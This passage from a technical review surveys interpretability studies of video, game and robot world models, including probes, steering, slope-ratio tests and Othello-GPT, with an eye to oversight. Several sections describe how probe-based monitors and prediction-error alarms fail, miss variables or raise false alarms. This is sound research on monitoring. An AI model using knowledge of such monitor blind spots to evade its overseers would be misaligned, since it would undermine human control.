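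The best probe weights h₁ four times as heavily as h₂ because h₁ is less noisy. Removing the probe's axis (4, 1) leaves only h₁ − 4h₂, which equals −3 × speed plus noise. A second probe can recover speed from this with an R² of 0.93, so the procedure counts two dimensions. If the researcher had removed the axis (1, 1) instead, only h₁ − h₂ would have remained, which is pure noise, and the count would have been one.

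The same holds for any network. A linear probe trained to minimise squared error can beat guessing the average only if some weighted sum of the activations covaries with its target. For direction of motion θ, the covariances of each activation with cos θ define one axis, and those with sin θ define another. Once both axes are removed, no weighted sum of what remains covaries with either target, so every linear probe scores an R² of 0 at best on the same data. Removing two dimensions is therefore enough for direction, and removing one is enough for speed. A count of 40–50 probes is partly a result of removing the axes that the probes happened to use.

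The count measures redundancy, or how many separate readouts can recover the variable one after another. This is useful, but an overseer can't infer from it how many dimensions the variable occupies.

None of this shows that the model stores direction compactly. Removing the two axes might leave information that a linear probe can't use, and the average activations for different directions might trace a path through many dimensions, as with the sharply tuned units described earlier. But the videos contain only eight directions, so the eight average patterns can span at most seven dimensions around their common mean. Any further dimensions would have to come from noise or from how the code changes with speed and position. Measuring how many dimensions the average patterns span would have separated these possibilities.

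### Steering needs many axes

Joseph and colleagues also tried to steer direction by adjusting activations at layer 8 of V-JEPA 2 Large so that the direction probes would all give a chosen target angle. When they steered with a single probe, the decoded direction missed the target by more than 80° on average. When they used all the probes, the error fell below 0.5°.

They also tested whether steering changed the reading of a probe that was not used for steering. They built the steering axes from 240 videos, trained a separate probe on 103 others, and steered all 103 towards 90°. Without steering, the separate probe's reading was 82.9° from the target on average, because most of the balls were moving in other directions. The error was still above 50° with one to five steering probes, and was 11.9° with 20.

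So no single probe gives good control over direction. This doesn't show that no small set of axes would, as the two-unit example illustrates. Suppose a researcher pushes along the axis (4, 1) until the first probe's reading of speed has risen by 10. Unit 1 then rises by almost 12 but unit 2 by only about 3, so a readout that relies on unit 2 changes too little. Adding 10 to both units, which is also a push along a single axis, would produce the intended change in every readout.

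Researchers could test compactness fairly by steering along the differences between the average activations for different directions. Many units in the emergence zone have smooth cosine tuning, and their preferred directions together form a ring. Joseph and colleagues did try one low-dimensional alternative, steering in the plane of that ring, but it did not work well either. This result is their best evidence against a two-dimensional code, and it doesn't depend on counting probes.

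All of these results are probe readings taken after steering. A probe can read direction, and a push along many axes can change the reading. The results don't show whether steering changed where V-JEPA 2's predictor forecast the ball would be, so it is still an open question whether the model uses those axes to predict anything.

### From preprint to conference abstract

The conclusion of the February 2026 preprint argues against a "compact, reusable" physics state and in favour of task-specific codes and rule-of-thumb accounts of human intuitive physics. The abstract that Joseph and colleagues published at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, claims less about whether codes are shared across tasks. It still argues for distributed codes over compact physics-engine variables, but it uses "task-specific" only in the opening question and no longer mentions the perpendicular subspaces or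 the rule-of-thumb accounts. These points may have been cut for space rather than because of a change of mind, but the narrower claim fits the evidence better.

The ICML abstract makes a stronger claim about compactness than the earlier wording did, stating that steering video models takes "orders of magnitude" more dimensions than steering language models. The difference between dozens of dimensions and one is between one and two orders of magnitude. The comparison also mixes two kinds of test, since researchers usually judge the steering of a language model by what it writes, for example whether it refuses a request.

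### One vector for plausibility

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that a single vector is enough to steer plausibility in VideoMAE-base, a smaller, older, 12-layer relative of VideoMAE-v2. Alam trained a plausibility probe at layer 5, where accuracy peaked at 70.1%, and added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the activations of every patch. A large enough multiple made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and a multiple in the opposite direction made it classify every one as possible. When Alam removed one probe direction after another, accuracy fell close to chance after two or three.

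The steering result is weaker than it sounds, because the same layer-5 probe was used to steer the model and to score the result. Adding a probe's own weights to the activations is bound to raise its output. The held-out test by Joseph and colleagues was stricter because a separately trained probe had to detect the change.

Alam also found that pushes at layers 6–11 had no effect on the layer-5 reading, and took this to mean that plausibility is encoded at layer 5 and earlier. But a change at layer 6 cannot alter a reading already produced at layer 5, so this result was certain in advance. The more informative result is that pushes at layers 0–4 flipped the layer-5 reading, which means that the layers in between carry at least part of the change forward.

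The difference between two or three probes here and about 20 in V-JEPA 2 may be only weak evidence of a difference between the two codes. Removal stops when accuracy gets close to guessing, and accuracy that starts at 70% has less far to fall than accuracy that starts at 90%. Accuracy in VideoMAE-base is also 69.8% at the first layer, so this model has no jump like the one in V-JEPA 2. A small set of axes for plausibility is quite possible, but showing it would take a test that the steering vector doesn't pass by construction.

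### Harder videos

If a model had a general variable for "this is physically possible", a linear probe should be able to read it in unfamiliar settings too. *What, Where, and How* (Musa, Forghani et al., 2026) trained linear probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 using IntPhys 2, a newer benchmark with more varied and complex scenes. Two of the paper's authors also co-wrote the V-JEPA 2 study. The plausibility probes performed near chance at every layer of both models.

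The same kind of probe recognised camera movements such as panning and zooming, ranking a clip with the movement above one without it more than 90% of the time. Within single clips, the activations also traced smooth, nearly one-dimensional curves as the camera moved. That fits a compact code for camera motion, although almost anything that changes slowly over a short clip will trace a smooth curve.

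Two other groups did find a plausibility signal in IntPhys 2, though a modest one. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports 57.9% accuracy for V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% for VideoMAE-v2, where guessing gives 50%. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) scores probes on groups of four clips from the same scene. A group counts as correct only if both possible clips rank above both impossible ones, which a random order achieves one time in six. The best linear probes did so for 31% to 51% of scenes, depending on the model. Comparing clips within a scene may help because it cancels out differences between scenes that are unrelated to physics.

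Punzo and colleagues also tried a stronger readout that processes the patches over time instead of averaging them. On a second benchmark of closely matched video pairs, it raised the share of pairs classified correctly from 47.5% to 95.0% for the original V-JEPA. On IntPhys 2 the gains were smaller and less consistent. But a probe this powerful may supply part of the answer. Punzo and colleagues conclude that intuitive physics is not a uniform capability in these models. An overseer's plausibility alarm that is tuned on one kind of scene may therefore fail on another.

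### Readable physics in models that generate video

In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran the denoising steps of video diffusion models backwards, from an existing video towards the noise that would have produced it, and recorded the activations along the way. They then trained linear probes on these activations to tell possible videos from impossible ones.

Probe accuracy, averaged over layers and two benchmarks, was 81.27% for the diffusion model WAN-1.3B and 71.36% for V-JEPA 2 Large. Diffusion models of this kind work on a compressed version of the video. Probes on the compressed version alone had 50% accuracy, so the signal must arise inside the diffusion model. Probes also recovered a thrown ball's starting position almost perfectly, and its starting velocity with an R² of at least 0.88.

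Yet diffusion models can generate videos that break physical laws, and Esmati and colleagues cite other evaluations in which such models fail to extend simple mechanics beyond their training examples. A model can apparently contain a readable plausibility signal and still generate physically impossible videos. In their main experiments, Esmati and colleagues probe benchmark videos but do not check whether a model carries an "impossible" signal while it is generating an impossible event. The signal might be present but have no effect, or it might be missing in the cases where the video goes wrong.

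They did test which layers matter for generation. While WAN was generating a video, they added noise to the output of one of its 30 layers at a time, then used their probes to measure how much less plausible the finished video became. Noise had the largest effect around layers 3–5, whereas plausibility was easiest to read around layer 22. The best layer for reading a variable may therefore not be one where changing it affects the outcome.

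The probes' scores also depend on how many backward steps researchers use, falling from 82% with 100 steps to 57% with 20. With 20 steps, the model could still rebuild the original video with only a mild loss of quality, so an overseer who checked only the rebuilt video could miss that the activations had become nearly useless for probing.

### Prediction error as a surprise alarm

An overseer might skip the probes and monitor the model's prediction error instead. If V-JEPA 2 predicts that a ball will land on a shelf and the ball falls through, its prediction should be far from what the camera records. Researchers often treat such a large error as a sign of physical surprise.

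Hristov and colleagues tested this with simulated videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the sphere either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling. Stopping is physically possible only with the platform, and continuing to fall only with the opening. The researchers gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 of 48 frames and measured its prediction error on the rest.

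On average, the error was higher when the sphere stopped than when it passed through, both over the opening and over the platform. This order is correct over the opening, where there was nothing to stop the sphere, but wrong over the platform, where passing through solid material should have produced the higher error.

The researchers then chose an alarm threshold on separate scenes and applied it to new ones. The threshold's accuracy was 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% over the platform, averaging 53.9%. It produced false alarms on about 69% of the physically possible clips, including every clip in which the sphere correctly came to rest on the platform.

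In a separate set of videos, repeating a single frame often produced more prediction error than the original moving clip, while shifting the colours of the whole clip lowered the error. Prediction error measures how hard a clip is to predict, which depends on more than physics. These were simulated scenes with a narrow range of cameras and colours, so the exact rates won't carry over to a real robot. But an overseer would need to test for effects like these before using prediction error as an alarm.

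### Measuring use by damaging predictions

*Event-Conditioned Diagnostics of Kinematic, Contact, and Object-Permanence Structure* (Liu and Chen, 2026) scores interventions by their effect on the model's own predictions instead of by another probe. It studies small networks that take eight frames of moving objects as input and predict the next eight. Liu and Chen found the axes that readouts use for motion, contact between objects, and objects hidden from view, then suppressed those axes and measured how much worse the predictions became.

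Damaging a network almost anywhere can make its predictions worse, so as controls, Liu and Chen also suppressed random axes and axes for a different variable. The result was clearest for contact, where suppressing the contact axes made collision predictions worse. Suppressing the hidden-object axes also made predictions worse when an object was out of sight, but the comparison with the controls was mixed.

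These networks receive the objects' positions and velocities as numbers, so they don't have to find the objects in a video first. The result therefore doesn't settle how V-JEPA 2 represents a ball. Researchers could run the same test on V-JEPA 2 by suppressing the direction axes at layer 8, measuring how far its predictor misplaces the ball, and comparing that error with the error from suppressing the same number of random axes.

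## When can a variable be read, and does the model use it?

A probe can fail to find a variable in a video model because the video doesn't reveal the variable, because training didn't require the network to keep it, or because the network stores it in a form that a linear probe can't read. These cases are hard to tell apart in a finished model such as V-JEPA 2, since retraining it with one design choice changed would take a lot of compute. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small simulated world called PokeWorld and trained their own models in it, changing one design choice at a time. They also checked whether each model's forecasts depended on the variables they were probing for.

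### Objects that look alike but move differently

In PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes one object around a flat arena. The object always looks the same, but its mass m, drag γ and contact stiffness k change from one episode to the next. Its velocity v follows the equation

m dv/dt = f_c − γmv + f_w

where f_c is the force from the finger and f_w is the force from the walls. The finger's force has size k d^(3/2), where d is how far the finger presses into the object.

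Each parameter shows up in a different part of the motion. When nothing touches the object, both forces are zero and the mass cancels out, so the speed decays as |v(t)| = |v(0)| e^(−γt). An object with a drag of 2 loses 63% of its speed in half a second, whatever its mass. Mass matters when the finger hits the object, because the same shove changes a heavy object's velocity less. Stiffness sets the height and duration of the peak in contact force but has little effect on where the object goes.

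A single image shows none of this. Over time, a model can use up to three streams of data: small grey images, the finger's position and velocity (proprioception), and touch, including the peak force during each step.

Before testing any world model, Tan and colleagues trained supervised networks to estimate the three parameters from 16 steps of recordings. Given all the streams from recordings that included contact, these networks reached an R² of 0.71 for mass, 0.41 for drag and 0.78 for stiffness. When the object only glided, they recovered drag from the images alone with an R² of 0.99. So if a probe fails to find drag in a world model during a glide, a lack of information in the sensor data can't be the reason.

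The world models are JEPAs with about five million parameters. An encoder turns each step into an embedding, a transformer combines the history into a latent state h, and several output heads predict the embeddings 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead. Some versions also predict future touch or proprioception. Tan and colleagues trained every version on the same 4,000 episodes with three random seeds, then fitted linear probes to h.

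### Touch as an input and touch as a target

The table gives the R² of those probes in recordings that included contact.

| Model receives | Model predicts, besides embeddings | Stiffness | Mass | Drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Nothing else | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Images, proprioception, touch | Nothing else | −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Images | Proprioception | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Images | Touch | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
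| Images | Proprioception, touch | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Images, proprioception, touch | Proprioception, touch | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.12 |

The second model received the whole touch stream, yet a probe for stiffness did no better than guessing. The fourth model never received touch but had to predict it, and the probe scored 0.43.

Tan and colleagues explain this by whether keeping stiffness in h lowers the training error. An output head trained on squared error does best by predicting the average outcome given h, so keeping stiffness in h helps only if that average depends on stiffness. The peak contact force depends on stiffness, but future embeddings hardly do, because stiffness hardly changes where the object goes. A further experiment with one seed supports this explanation. As they cut the weight of contact frames in the touch error from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the score for stiffness fell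 from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00.

The world model's 0.43 for stiffness is higher than the −0.03 that the supervised network scored from images and actions alone. This is probably because the supervised network received only the object's path, extracted from the images, while the world model received whole frames and could also use the finger's position. The supervised scores show what one estimator achieved, and Tan and colleagues don't treat them as upper limits.

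A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the second model discarded stiffness. Tan and colleagues also tried nonlinear probes for stiffness, which scored 0.00. But the nonlinear probes also scored 0.00 for mass in the same model, even though the linear probe scored 0.21, so their failure on stiffness is weak evidence that the model discarded it.

The same pattern appeared in recordings of a real robot arm with a force sensor at its wrist. An untrained network that received the force readings passed them along, and a probe could read the current force with an R² of 0.91. After the network was trained on visual targets alone, the score on unfamiliar tasks was −0.16, compared with 0.88 when force was one of the targets. Training can therefore make a variable unreadable even though the sensor delivers it at every step. Training a network to predict force from images without giving it the force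 readings did not help here (−0.21), so the result for stiffness in PokeWorld doesn't carry over to every sensor.

### Looking sixteen steps ahead

How far ahead a model predicts also affects how well its variables can be read. Tan and colleagues trained models on images alone, with a strong penalty to prevent collapse. When the model predicted only the next step, probes scored 0.05 for the object's position and 0.11 for its velocity. When it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead, they scored 0.90 and 0.35. With three output heads that all predicted the next step, and the same total weight in training, the scores were 0.34 and 0.18, so having more heads explains only part of the improvement.

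With a weaker penalty, position was already fairly readable from the next-step model, and its readability rose much less, from 0.85 to 0.99. The readability of velocity rose from 0.30 to 0.64.

Velocity benefits because errors in it have little effect on the next frame. An object moving at 0.4 units per second travels only 0.02 units in one step, less than a quarter of its own radius. Over 16 steps it could travel up to 0.32 units, so a model that no longer tracks its velocity will make a large error.

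Training may also affect how compactly a model stores physics. Joseph and colleagues contrast their video encoders with a transformer trained on simulations of partial differential equations, such as those that describe fluid flow. They report that low-dimensional changes to the transformer's activations can correspond to recognisable physical phenomena. They conclude that compact state variables are not guaranteed and depend critically on the training domain and objective. But the two kinds of model may differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference matters. PokeWorld gives firmer evidence that the objective matters, though for readability rather than compactness.

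### Does the forecast change when the drag changes?

Tan and colleagues used a second test to find out whether forecasts depend on a parameter. Across many episodes, they fitted a straight line to show how a forecast, such as the distance an object will glide, changes with drag while the starting state and the other parameters stay fixed. They fitted another line to what actually happened in the simulator. The slope ratio compares the two:

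S = (slope of the forecast) / (slope of the true outcome)

Suppose raising the drag by 1 shortens the true glide by 10 cm. If the forecast glide also shortens by 10 cm, S is 1. If it doesn't change, S is 0, and if it gets longer, S is negative.

For the model that received and predicted every stream, S was 1.04 on glides. Its forecasts were somewhat too short overall, but they shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate. Yet drag was only partly readable. Probes read it much better on glides than on recordings with contact, but still scored well below the supervised network's 0.99.

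A model could forecast a glide correctly without containing a readable drag variable. For example, its latent state might hold an object's speed at two moments, and the model might estimate the next speed as twice the current speed minus the earlier one.

| Object | Earlier speed | Current speed | Estimated next speed | True next speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.32 |
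| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.81 |

The estimate, a weighted sum of two numbers, is close for all three objects. Drag depends on the ratio of the two speeds, which is 0.8 for A and B and 0.9 for C. No weighted sum of the speeds gives that ratio for objects of every speed, so a linear probe can't recover drag exactly. Something similar may be happening in PokeWorld, where the model's 16-step forecast is also a weighted sum of the numbers in h, plus a term for the planned actions.

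The opposite mismatch appeared in a model that received the object's position and velocity as inputs and had extra training targets, which the researchers designed to make the parameters readable. One of these targets was the change in the logarithm of the object's speed over four steps, which equals −0.2γ during a glide and is therefore proportional to drag. Probes could read drag on glides almost perfectly, but the forecast distance increased with drag instead of decreasing. The extra target encourages the network to store drag, but it doesn't force the head that forecasts future embeddings to use drag correctly. It remains unexplained why the forecast distance increased with drag rather than staying the same.

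The slope ratio shows that forecasts vary with the real object's drag, but not which activations carry that information. To find out, researchers would still have to change the activations.

### Pushes, impacts and releases

A model may also use a parameter in one situation and ignore it in another. The model with a slope ratio of 1.04 on glides had a ratio close to 0 when it forecast how an object would move after the finger stopped pushing it. During the push, drag affects the motion much less than the finger does, so the motion before release contains little information about drag.

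Tan and colleagues compared three models at moments when each parameter should matter: a push against a resting object for mass, an impact for stiffness and a release for drag. For mass and stiffness, the slope ratio measures how the predicted effect of the action depends on the parameter.

| Parameter | Measurement | Baseline | With extra targets | Given the true parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
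| Mass | Probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass | Slope ratio | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Stiffness | Probe R² | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Stiffness | Slope ratio | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Drag | Probe R² | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag | Slope ratio | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |

The extra targets made drag far more readable but hardly changed how much the forecasts depended on it. Even the model that received the true mass and drag as inputs captured only a little over half of their effect. The models captured more of the effect of stiffness, probably because all three had to predict peak force, which depends on it directly.

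The researchers then froze the networks and trained new output heads to predict the effect of a push. On the network with extra targets, a head trained to predict future embeddings had a relative error of 0.34, and supplying the true parameters lowered the error only to 0.33. A head trained directly on how far the push moved the object had an error of 0.19. Tan and colleagues conclude that the output head's training objective limits accuracy more than the content of the latent state.

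That conclusion is consistent with the errors but not with the slope ratios. On the baseline network, the directly trained head also had an error of 0.19, even though its predictions hardly depended on mass (S = 0.06). On the network with extra targets, S was 0.60. The content of the latent state therefore strongly affected whether the prediction used mass. An overseer can't tell from a low average error whether a model takes a particular variable into account.

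### A box sliding towards someone

Suppose a warehouse robot shoves boxes across the floor, and the boxes slow down as objects do in PokeWorld. A box launched at speed v glides a total distance of v/γ, where γ is its drag. At 1 metre per second, a box with a drag of 2 stops after 50 cm, while a box with a drag of 1 travels a metre. If someone is standing 80 cm away, only the box with the lower drag will hit them.

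If the forecasts use drag but a probe can't read it well, a monitor that relies on the probe will tend to miss slippery boxes. In PokeWorld, drag varies evenly between 0.5 and 4, with an average of 2.25. A probe with an R² of 0.3 would give readings close to that average for most objects. Its readings for an object with a true drag of 0.5 would average about 1.7. An alarm set to sound below 1 would rarely go off for such a box, even though the robot's forecast correctly shows the box sliding far. An overseer might wrongly conclude that the robot can't distinguish slippery boxes from ordinary ones.

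If drag can be read from a model but affects its forecasts with the wrong sign, the monitor would show the correct drag for the slippery box, and an overseer would expect the robot to push it gently. But the planner would predict that slippery boxes stop sooner than others, so the robot might push harder and cause a collision. The drag reading would still be accurate, and a separate safety system could use it to calculate v/γ and stop the robot.

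To test for this second failure, the overseer has to vary the drag, record the forecasts and compare them with actual outcomes. Labelled latent states alone are not enough. These tests are easy to run in a simulator but slow with real boxes.

### Ball positions in Atari games

Outside PokeWorld, several studies have probed world models trained to play games or control simulated machines. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 discrete tokens and uses a transformer to predict the next tokens. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise with a network that narrows to a bottleneck and then widens.

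In Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, the best linear probes read the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with an R² of 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, which has a simpler picture, the probes reached 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball. The probes also read the paddle's position and the game score in Breakout almost perfectly, but so did a linear probe on the raw pixels, so those results don't show what the models learned.

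The ball's position is more informative, because the same raw-pixel probe scored −1.31 for it. A score that far below zero suggests that the probe fitted chance patterns in its training frames, and a better probe might have got more out of the pixels. In IRIS, the component that converts frames into tokens comes before the transformer and already gives a score of 0.83. The transformer adds only 0.02. Zhang did not probe any velocities, and a model needs the ball's velocity to predict where it goes next.

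Whether a variable can be read also depends on where in the model researchers look. At one stage after DIAMOND's bottleneck in Breakout, the activations encoded the ball's horizontal position, but not in a form that a weighted sum could recover. A linear probe for the position scored −0.27, while a small neural network trained as a probe scored 0.91.

To test whether IRIS uses these variables, Zhang added multiples of the probe's weight vector to the activations halfway through the transformer and measured how much the predicted next-token probabilities changed. The size of the push correlated with the size of the change at about 0.97. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the model uses the variables, but pushing harder in almost any direction will change the output more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also doesn't check whether the predicted ball moved.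 Pushes along the ball directions had about one-sixteenth the effect of equal pushes along the paddle direction. The Atari results are therefore good evidence that position can be read from the models, but weak evidence that the models use it.

### A better planner with a less readable block

LeWorldModel is a JEPA with 15 million parameters that learns from images and actions without reward. It plans by searching for actions whose predicted final latent state is closest to the encoding of a goal image. One of its tasks is Push-T, in which the agent must push a block to a target position and angle.

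Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found in *LeWorldModel* that linear probes could read the agent's position, the block's position and the block's angle from the 192-dimensional latent state. The correlations with the true values were 0.974, 0.986 and 0.902. Small neural networks trained as probes reached at least 0.990 for all three. These results don't show whether the variables are stored compactly, since the probes could use all 192 dimensions.

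Maes and colleagues also measured prediction error when something impossible happened. In three environments, the error rose sharply when objects teleported but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. This result looks more promising than V-JEPA 2's on the falling-sphere test, where the error was often higher for the possible event. But a teleport is a large, sudden change that also breaks the scene's visual continuity, and the test included no possible event comparable to the sphere coming to rest on a platform.

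The original LeWorldModel predicts one step at a time and feeds each prediction back in. *Fast LeWorldModel* (Gao and Xu, 2026) predicts the state after one, two or more actions directly from the current state, which is quicker and stops errors from building up. Gao and Xu report that this raised the average success rate over four tasks from 85.8% to 90.5%. On Push-T, both versions succeeded 96% of the time, and the fast version's predictions were more accurate.

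But the block's angle became harder to read with a linear probe. The correlation fell from 0.902 to 0.828, so the probe accounted for about 69% of the variation instead of 81%. A nonlinear probe's error, however, fell by more than half. The fast model apparently keeps more precise information about the angle but stores it less linearly. An overseer who upgraded to the fast model would get a planner at least as good but a worse linear monitor, and could not tell from success rates that the monitor had got worse.

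This result also complicates the PokeWorld finding that predicting several steps ahead made position and velocity easier to read. Both methods train on several horizons, but Gao and Xu also changed the design of the predictor. Longer horizons may make a model more likely to keep a variable without ensuring that the variable stays in linear form.

### Swinging up a pole without predicting it

*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tests whether a robot that performs a task well also has a world model that predicts the task well. It covers DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple simulated machines, including CartPole, where a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it.

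They call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Let f be the true rule that gives the next state from the current state s and action a, let r give the latent state that corresponds to s, and let f̂ be the learned dynamics. The first condition is

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every s and a

The first condition is that predicting in latent space must give the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it. The second is that two different states never have the same latent state. This rules out collapsed models, which would easily meet the first condition.

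To measure the first condition, the researchers start the model from a real recording, have it predict forward using the recorded actions, and compare its predicted latent states with encodings of what happened. They call the resulting R² latent rollout consistency. A faithful model scores 100% at every step.

The table shows some of the CartPole results. The versions that received an image also got the true velocities, but only at the start of each prediction.

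| Model | Input | Consistency after 10 steps | After 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | Exact state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| TD-MPC2 | One image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | Exact state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| LeWorldModel | One image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

With images, TD-MPC2 earned almost its full reward, although its predictions after 30 steps were nearly useless. TD-MPC2 learns from reward, and its policy and value networks may make up for a poor dynamics model. LeWorldModel has to rely on its predictions to choose actions. Its predictions were accurate for 30 steps, but LeWorldModel still failed because swinging up the pole takes longer.

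According to the abstract, none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling the environment. This is more accurate for the models trained on images than for the whole set, since LeWorldModel with exact states combined near-perfect consistency on CartPole with a high reward. The consistency scores come from random actions, chosen to cover many states, while the rewards come from each model's own controller, so a model might predict better in the states its controller usually visits than its score suggests. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present the results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies accurate dynamics, not as evidence that all world models fail this way.

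A controlled experiment shows that probes can miss errors in a world model's predicted transitions. The researchers used the true CartPole simulator as a planner's world model and added noise to its transitions. Probes on the current state stayed perfect while the rewards fell. In another version, they kept the transitions exact and added noise to the encoder. Consistency collapsed over long predictions, but the rewards could stay high. Low consistency can therefore come from small errors in the starting state, even when the model's transitions are correct.

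In models trained on images, nonlinear probes could recover positions well but were less accurate for velocities. Supplying the velocities improved the predictions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel but not those of DreamerV3. The form of the information also mattered. When the researchers scrambled the exact CartPole state with a reversible function, which preserves all the information, LeWorldModel could solve the task after one layer of scrambling but not after two.

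These results are a particular problem for auditing a robot's plans, which depends on reading predicted states. A readout that works perfectly on the current state would give a wrong answer if the prediction had drifted, and the robot's record of success wouldn't reveal the error.

### A video model that can't say which way the ball went

A model can also fail to use a readable variable when it answers questions. In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested video-language models, which answer written questions about videos. They showed the models simple clips of one object moving left, right, up or down and asked for the direction. In these models, a vision encoder processes the frames, a projector converts the result into vectors that a language model can take in, and the language model produces the answer.

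The researchers used linear probes to trace the direction of motion through LLaVA-Video-7B. They shuffled the four answer options for each question, so the model had to connect the direction with the right letter each time.

| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 99.8% |
| Probe after the projector | 96.5% |
| Probe on the video tokens inside the language model | 98.1% |
| Probe at the position where the model produces its answer | 95.3% |
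| The model's own answers | 27.6% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy. The model carries the direction almost all the way to its answer but fails to connect it with the right option. Lee and colleagues call this a direction binding gap and found it in several other models. Step-by-step prompts and coordinate grids raised accuracy slightly, to at most 34.7%. The model also did badly when it could answer in its own words, so the multiple-choice format isn't the cause.

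The probe is a far more reliable guide to the object's direction than the model's answer, but it can't predict what the model will say. After Lee and colleagues trained the model further on 100,000 synthetic clips, it answered 99.7% of questions about similar clips correctly. Direction had been almost perfectly readable before this training too, when the model was practically guessing, so probe accuracy alone could not have distinguished the model before training from the model after it.

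The improvement carried over only partly to more complicated clips. With photographic cut-outs moving over natural backgrounds, the model's answers were 12.1 percentage points less accurate than the probe. The researchers calculated a vector for each direction of motion from differences between average activations. In the later layers, the vectors for simple and complicated clips pointed almost the same way, but those for complicated clips were shorter. Restoring only their length recovered much of the lost accuracy. This is direct evidence that the trained model uses the direction signal, because accuracy was measured on the model's own answers rather than on another probe's readings.

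## Do language and game models keep one shared world state?

A model that predicts text or game moves never sees the situation the sequence describes, so it has to infer any state it tracks from the sequence. Board games are a convenient place to look for such a state because researchers can compute the true position after every move.

### A board inferred from moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Othello-GPT received only lists of moves, such as C5 or F4, from 20 million random legal games, and learned to predict a legal next move. It had no information about the rules or the shape of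 the board.

The model's top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer, compared with about 27% in an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, got as few as 1.7% wrong, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network tracks the board in a nonlinear form. To test whether the network uses this representation to predict moves, they adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one disc. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could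 have led to that board.

### "Mine" is easier to read than "black"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), rather than by colour. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%.

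The reason is the same as for the two-unit code for a locked door. If the network stores two numbers, r for whose disc it is and p for whose turn it is, the disc's colour is the product r × p.

| Disc belongs to | r | About to move | p | Colour, r × p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player about to move | +1 | Black | +1 | +1 (black) |
| Player about to move | +1 | White | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | −1 | Black | +1 | −1 (white) |
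| Opponent | −1 | White | −1 | +1 (black) |

A linear probe can't recover this product, but a nonlinear probe can multiply the two numbers. The linear colour probe's 75% is about what it would score by recognising empty squares and guessing the rest. About 53% of squares are empty, and guessing would get half of the other 47% right, for a total of 76.5%.

The network would gain little by storing each disc's colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal in Othello depends only on which discs are the player's own and which are the opponent's. If an overseer's linear probe fails, the overseer may therefore have chosen the wrong label for a variable that the network stores in a simple form.

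Nanda and colleagues also steered the network by adding the vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at every layer. They compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. When they changed a disc's owner, steering reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.72 to 0.10. In a similar test where they erased a disc, the average with steering was 0.02.

Steering along one direction is enough for each change here, whereas steering with a single probe failed in V-JEPA 2. The evidence is also stronger, because the researchers scored the network's own predictions instead of another probe's readings. A linear readout needs at most two dimensions for each square's state, and the network uses that state to make its predictions. Reading the whole board takes up to 124 of the 512 dimensions, with up to two for each of the 60 squares that start empty and one for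 each of the four central squares.

### A shared board built from local rules

A person would find the current position by replaying the game move by move. Nanda and colleagues note that the network can't do this, because it would need about 60 layers and has only eight.

Researchers who later analyzed the network found many rules that work only in one part of the board. For example, one neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. It is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct it. Other neurons respond to particular arrangements of discs that make a certain move legal. The researchers thought the network was best described as a collection of independent rules, though they couldn't rule out that it also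 uses a single compact algorithm.

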